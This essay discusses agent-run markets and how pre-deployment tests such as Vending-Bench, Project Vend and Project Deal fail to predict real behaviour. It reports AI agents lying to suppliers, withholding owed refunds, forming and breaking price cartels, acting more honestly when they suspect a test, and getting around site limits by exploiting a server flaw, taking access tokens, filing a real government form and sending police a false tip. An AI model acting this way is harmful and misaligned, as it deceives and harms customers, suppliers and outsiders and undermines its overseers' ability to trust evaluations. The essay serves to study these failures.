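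At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped futures trading for five seconds, after which futures prices steadied and began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling because they still had too few buyers. A pause in one market can evidently help that market without protecting connected markets.

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes similar circuit breakers for agent markets. They would trip if transactions suddenly jumped or one group seized most of the computing power. The mildest response would be to raise fees or slow down particular agents, and the strongest would be to halt all non-essential activity until somebody had investigated. Judging by the 2010 flash crash, the rules would also have to cover the exchange between agent currency and dollars, because arbitrageurs there would spread a crash from one economy to the other.

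Today's agent payments are too small for contagion on that scale. The 2010 sell order was worth nearly 80 times as much as all the x402 payments that Hodge counted over sixteen months. The more immediate risk may come from the controls, because the power to halt a market or freeze its exchange is valuable to anyone who can seize it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful companies, or a sufficiently capable group of agents, might take over the body that runs the controls and disable them or use them against others. They call for overseers who are accountable and can't be corrupted, but don't explain how to get them.

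### Equal budgets and the envy test

A separate currency would also let its designers decide how much each participant starts with. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a method from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which everyone receives the same amount of money and bids for shared resources. The outcome is fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own (the envy test).

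Suppose the furniture importer and a toy maker each receive 100 credits. Their agents bid for a block of computing time and a day's access to a port-data archive.

| | Most the importer would pay | Most the toy maker would pay | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 70 | 45 | Importer | 45 |
| Computing | 40 | 60 | Toy maker | 40 |

Each item sells at the price where the other bidder drops out. The importer ends up with the archive and 55 credits, which it values at 125 credits in total. It values the toy maker's computing and 60 leftover credits at 100. The toy maker values its own result at 120 and the importer's at 100. Neither would swap with the other, so the auction passes.

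The result depends on competent bidding. If the toy maker's agent stops bidding for the archive at 20 credits instead of 45, the importer gets the archive and keeps 80 credits. The toy maker would value that combination at 125, more than its own 120, so the test fails even though both started with equal budgets. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that a stronger agent may also get more work out of the same computing power, an advantage no auction removes.

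Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment published in April 2026, suggests that such differences matter in real bargaining. AI agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each of whom had $100 to spend, AI Directory reports. In two of the four parallel markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, according to The Decoder.

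VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Opus agents sold items for $2.68 more on average than weaker agents, bought them for $2.45 less, and completed about two more deals each. The 186 deals averaged roughly $22, so each price difference was more than a tenth of a typical price. Participants did not clearly notice when they had the weaker agent, so they would have had little reason to complain or ask for a better one. The agents haggled over prices, and a well-designed auction might leave less room for skill.

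The gains from better bargains can also compound. Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which capable agents earn more, buy more computing and become more capable still. Sealing the economy would not break this loop if agents could still buy computing with credits inside it. Starting everyone with equal budgets wouldn't break it either, unless the designers regularly reset the balances or limited how much computing one owner could hold. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes taxing excessive accumulation of computing power for this reason.

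Equal budgets also need a fairly tight boundary. If the importer could buy another 1,000 credits for $1,000, the two bidders would no longer be equal. And if budgets went to agents instead of people, an owner could collect several by opening more identities. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest proof of personhood, a credential that shows an account belongs to a unique human being. BrightID verifies people through their connections to others it has already verified, and Worldcoin scans their irises. With either system, the auction would still ignore the preferences of people who have no agent or don't want one.

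### Paying agents to pursue a public goal

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes a "mission economy", a market whose currency rewards progress towards a goal that society has agreed on. The idea comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on public investment. For example, agents might earn credits for cutting a campus's energy use or sharing out water in a farming district. Tomašev and colleagues argue that agents could be easier to coordinate this way than people, whose motives are more complicated, and that smart contracts could check some results automatically.

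They also report that mission-led policies have yet to deliver in many of the areas where governments and researchers have proposed them. Critics say these policies oversimplify contested goals, rely too much on top-down direction, consult too few groups, favour chosen winners and cause side effects. An agent currency would solve none of these problems, since people would still have to choose the mission and decide how to measure it.

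A bad measure would be expensive because agents could quickly exploit it. Suppose a campus normally uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a month and pays one credit for each kilowatt-hour saved compared with the previous month. An agent that controls the heating could push use up to 12,000 one month, return it to normal the next and collect 2,000 credits, even though the campus used 2,000 kilowatt-hours more than normal over the two months. A fixed baseline would stop this, but the campus would have to adjust it for cold winters and new buildings, and the agent might influence those adjustments. Paying in credits that buy only computing would make the trick less profitable for the agent's owner, but would also give the owner less reason to save energy.

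## What tests before deployment show about behaviour in a real market

Before launching its energy scheme, the campus could simulate a year of it and check whether any agent inflated its energy use to earn credits later. A test market like this is a sealed economy, meaning that its money buys nothing outside. It is cheap and safe, but it differs from the market where the agent will work. These differences can mislead an evaluator, because an agent may cheat in the test but treat real customers well, or pass the test and then cheat them.

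### Five ways a test can mislead

Tests before deployment can make an agent look better or worse than it would be in a real market. Nobody loses real money in a test, so an agent may treat it as a game and cheat simulated customers when it would have treated real ones fairly. A purchasing agent that pays sensible prices in a simulation may also overpay in a real market, where a seller could gain $10,000 by fooling it.

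A short test misses any fraud that takes longer to prepare than the test lasts. If a freight agent would work honestly for six months to build a record and then steal its customers' payments, a one-month test would show only honest work. But an agent that knows when a test ends may cheat near the end, even if it would stay honest in a market with no closing date.

Many test markets give each agent one name for the whole run. An agent therefore can't cheat and then restart under a new name, so it can look more honest than it would be on x402, where a new wallet is free. A test without ratings can make a seller look less honest than it would be in a market that has them, because a seller with no record to lose may be more willing to cheat.

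In these tests, language models often play the other buyers and sellers. If those models accept every claim they read, lying is more profitable in the test than it would be among experienced traders. If they are all honest, the evaluator doesn't learn how easily others can cheat the agent.

A test usually examines one version of an agent, but the mix of agents in a market changes as some survive and others don't. The businesses in Magentic Marketplace, for example, could not learn from earlier sales. Suppose a test correctly shows that 2% of selling agents cheat. If owners copy profitable agents and the ratio of cheats to honest agents rises by 10% a month, cheats will make up about 17% of sellers after two years. If customers drive the cheats out instead, the test will have overstated the problem.

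### A simulated year with a vending machine

The closest available comparison between simulated and real markets comes from vending machines, which AI agents have run both in simulation and in real offices. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, built the simulation. Its original Vending-Bench tested whether a model could manage a business coherently over a long period. *Vending-Bench 2* adds suppliers that overcharge or go out of business, late deliveries, and customers who demand refunds.

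The agent starts with $500 and a machine in San Francisco. It looks for suppliers online, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to its prompt, only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

The threat of bankruptcy is mild. The agent pays $2 a day for the machine, and the run ends early only if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. An agent that bought nothing could pay the fee for 250 days from its starting money. Survival pressure is therefore unlikely to explain misconduct by models that finish the year with thousands of dollars.

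The balances below, each an average of five or six runs, and most of the reports of misconduct come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The business publication Inc. Russia describes how Opus 5 treated suppliers and customers.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods they had not charged for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
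| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival suppliers' offers, ignored valid refund requests |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 a can for soda. Its supplier had refused to sell at $1.00, but the model told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00. The second supplier matched that price, so the lie saved 35 cents a can. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices.

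These lies may be more profitable in the simulation than they would be outside it, since a real wholesaler might know what its competitors charge. The simulation may also understate how much business an agent would lose by refusing refunds. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, season, weather and price among the influences on sales, but doesn't mention complaints or ratings. An agent that expects to lose no business by refusing a refund has only moral reasons to give one. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then kept the money because "every dollar matters".

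The model with the highest balance never lied, so lying wasn't necessary for a high score. Opus 5's average is uncertain by about $2,100 either way, so its $645 lead over Grok 4.7 could be chance. The balances leave out what an owner would pay to run the model, which Andon Labs puts at $810 a year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these costs reduces Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

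### Rival machines on the same street

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and cooperate, but each is scored separately. In the games that Inc. Russia describes, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 knew that their rivals were AIs but not which models they were. They could also complain to management, which accepted every complaint but never acted on any.

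GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all the sellers set a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50 a bottle. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched the new price the next day. Sol then asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement.

The one-cent cut reduced Sol's profit on a bottle from 65 cents to 64. If each machine had been selling ten bottles a day and Sol took all of Opus's customers, Sol's daily profit would have risen from $6.50 to $12.80. Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six of its games. It broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. It sold goods wholesale to rivals, offered discounts to those that kept to the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war against those that refused.

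Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times across its games and rejected it each time, and neither GPT-6 Sol nor Grok 4.7 colluded with it. Tests of Opus 5 would therefore have been a poor guide to how Opus 5.5 behaved. The difference may not be due to the model alone, because Opus 5.5 also faced different rivals. A cartel needs at least two sellers, so any agent looks better when its rivals never propose one.

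Some models may collude more simply because they communicate more. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when competing with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many messages as Opus 4.8. Their collusion rates might differ much less in a market where agents can't easily contact competitors.

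All three of the newest models had lower average balances when they competed than when they ran alone. GPT-6 Sol's balance fell by 27%, Grok 4.7's by 25% and Opus 5.5's by 12%. A solo score is therefore a poor forecast of earnings in a crowded market, and the size of the error depends on the model.

### Agents that recognise the test

Andon Labs' researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation, according to Inc. Russia. TechRadar reports signs that Opus 4.6 knew this too. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) recounts that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the paper that described the benchmark, including how the simulation calculates demand. It also suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. Andon Labs' public description mentions both hazards, so these suspicions were partly right.

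Fable 5.2 came 12th. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and it haggled weakly. If it was cautious because it suspected the suppliers weren't real, the test understated what it could earn when it believed they were. A published test can become less useful once models have read about it. Even the company name in the prompt, "Vendings and Stuff", is a clue, because Anthropic has written about a real shop with the same name.

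Awareness of a test can also make a model look more honest. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This single task had nothing to do with markets, so the numbers don't transfer to selling, but the same method would work for testing agents that sell.

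It is more useful to know what a model does when it suspects a test than how often it suspects one. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested influenced a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse.

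Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that a model's awareness of being in a simulation is not a reason to dismiss what it did. According to Inc. Russia, Petersson says people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can. An agent that lies to suppliers because it thinks they are simulated would also lie to real suppliers if it thought the same about them.

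### A real shop with real customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the same job with real goods and money. Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius took orders from staff through the chat service Slack, while people stocked the shelves and checked its purchases.

In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Willison notes in *Project Vend* that Claudius was told in its instructions that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but this did not make it bargain hard. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

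For the second phase, the company switched to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and records of what each item had cost. It also required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

Claudius also got a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it refused, though it refused more than a hundred. Both agents ran on the same model, so the manager shared many of Claudius's weaknesses. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed one name. Claudius then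 seemed to confuse naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that staff had elected a colleague as chief executive. The agents also nearly agreed to a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, until somebody pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Claudius failed by giving customers too much, whereas the simulated shopkeepers in Vending-Bench withheld refunds they owed. Real money is only one possible reason for the difference. Claudius also ran on older models than those in the table, and its customers were colleagues who enjoyed trying to trick it. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them act like friends rather than businesspeople. Measuring the effect of real money would require running one model with the same instructions in both settings.

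Project Vend also had no competing AI shops, so it can't show whether Claudius would have fixed prices. Other real deployments have been similarly small. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines at AI companies and related firms, with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025*. Anthropic remarks that simulations like Vending-Bench have limits, but these deployments do too, because a few friendly offices are an unusual market.

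### A market among colleagues

In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude agents traded employees' belongings, with agents on both sides of each sale. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes, and the agents then bargained without asking anyone for approval. One agent bought a participant a snowboard identical to one they already had. The main market had more than 500 items, and sales came to just over $4,000.

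The agents had little reason to cheat. Buyers and sellers worked for the same company and met to exchange the goods, so nobody could take the money and return under another name. Anthropic also says it did not make the market especially competitive. An evaluator would learn almost nothing about trade between anonymous wallets from the absence of serious fraud there.

Agents still made false statements. One agent, while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with its owner's dog, invented a story about moving into a new home. Anthropic attributes this to the model playing the part of a person online. The story served no obvious commercial purpose, so counting every falsehood as a response to market incentives would overstate their effect. Andon Labs' narrower definition of a lie would not catch every such case either, since an agent can deliberately invent something without profiting from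 it.

Customers' opinions were no better as a measure of how well their agents had done. The average price was $24.18 when the seller had the stronger model, Opus 4.5, and the buyer had the weaker Haiku 4.5, and $18.63 when both had Opus. Some of that gap may come from differences in the goods, because comparisons of the same item show a smaller advantage. Participants nevertheless gave the two models' deals nearly identical fairness ratings, 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 was even-handed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

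Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' higher asking prices. In Erlei and Meub's experiment, sellers' instructions largely determined how honest the sellers were. The two results are compatible because an instruction may change whether an agent is willing to cheat without making it a better negotiator.

### When a test reaches real websites

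A test can also affect people who never agreed to take part. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on what Claude had done on live websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases:

- Claude Mythos Preview met an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a security flaw in the server and used it to finish its calculations there.
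- An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.
- Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to obtain data that normally costs money.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. It did so on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September.

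Anthropic considers the practical effects minimal, and the police had marked the tip as spam. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which a model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Similarly, in *Instrumental Choices*, agents took forbidden shortcuts mostly after finding the approved route blocked. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports a plan that also fits this description: Anthropic will remove or repair training environments that reward models for getting round restrictions on their tools.

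Earlier incidents in 2026 give some support to Petersson's worry about games and real life. In cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told models that they had no internet access when they did. The company later found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet.

Anthropic has suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It has dropped some public tests and moved others offline. New detection tools blocked every reported case when Anthropic tried them, but it already knew about those cases.

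Disconnecting a test from the real market protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic. If an evaluator tested a buying agent on real x402 sellers, for example, every purchase would add to the seller's sales figures, and any rating would stay on the ledger. A private copy of the market would avoid this, but the agent might notice that the sellers were fake.

### What an evaluator could change

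An evaluator can learn more about incentives by running the same agent in two markets that differ in one feature than by making one market as realistic as possible. Researchers have already run such comparisons for some features.

| What to change | What a change in behaviour would suggest | Closest published tests |
|---|---|---|
| How long the market lasts, and whether the agent knows when it ends | The agent is honest only while it has future sales to protect | Erlei and Meub compared one round with 16; Keppo and colleagues told agents to be patient or impatient |
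| The cost of a new identity | The agent cheats if it can restart cheaply | Gatta and colleagues varied it in a mathematical model; Karten and colleagues varied the number of fake identities but not their cost |
| Whether buyers can see a seller's past conduct | The agent protects its record only when others can see it | Erlei and Meub let buyers recognise sellers in some markets |
| Whether earnings convert into real money | Play money changes how the agent behaves | No direct test among these studies |
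| Which other agents take part | The agent's conduct depends on its rivals or customers | Vending-Bench Arena, Project Deal, Lee, and Keppo and colleagues |

TruthMarketTwin let sellers return under new identities, but its main comparison was between markets with and without warrants, and it didn't vary the cost of returning. Vending-Bench always lasts a year, and its agents know that. Researchers could easily give some agents a year and others an unknown closing date, then compare how the two groups treat refund requests in December.

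Testing the effect of real money is harder. Project Deal came close to the right design by running four versions of its market and carrying out the trades from only one. However, participants did not know which version was real, and Anthropic does not report telling the agents. A follow-up could tell the agents in one market that their deals were binding and the agents in another that theirs were practice. Both statements would have to be true, because the comparison would be useless if the model had learned to distrust them.

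Some features also need testing together. A free new identity is worth little to a cheat if buyers can't see the bad ratings on its old one. An evaluator could test four markets, combining cheap or expensive identities with visible or hidden ratings. Six runs of each would cost about $2,500 with GPT-6 Sol and $11,400 with Claude Opus 5.5 at Vending-Bench's prices.

An evaluator can find a common behaviour in six runs but will usually miss a rare one. If an agent commits a serious fraud in 2% of simulated years, six runs have only an 11% chance of including one. The evaluator would need 149 runs for a 95% chance, at a cost of about $15,500 with GPT-6 Sol or $121,000 with GPT-6 Astra. If 10,000 copies of that agent traded for a year in a market that matched the test, about 200 of them would commit the fraud.
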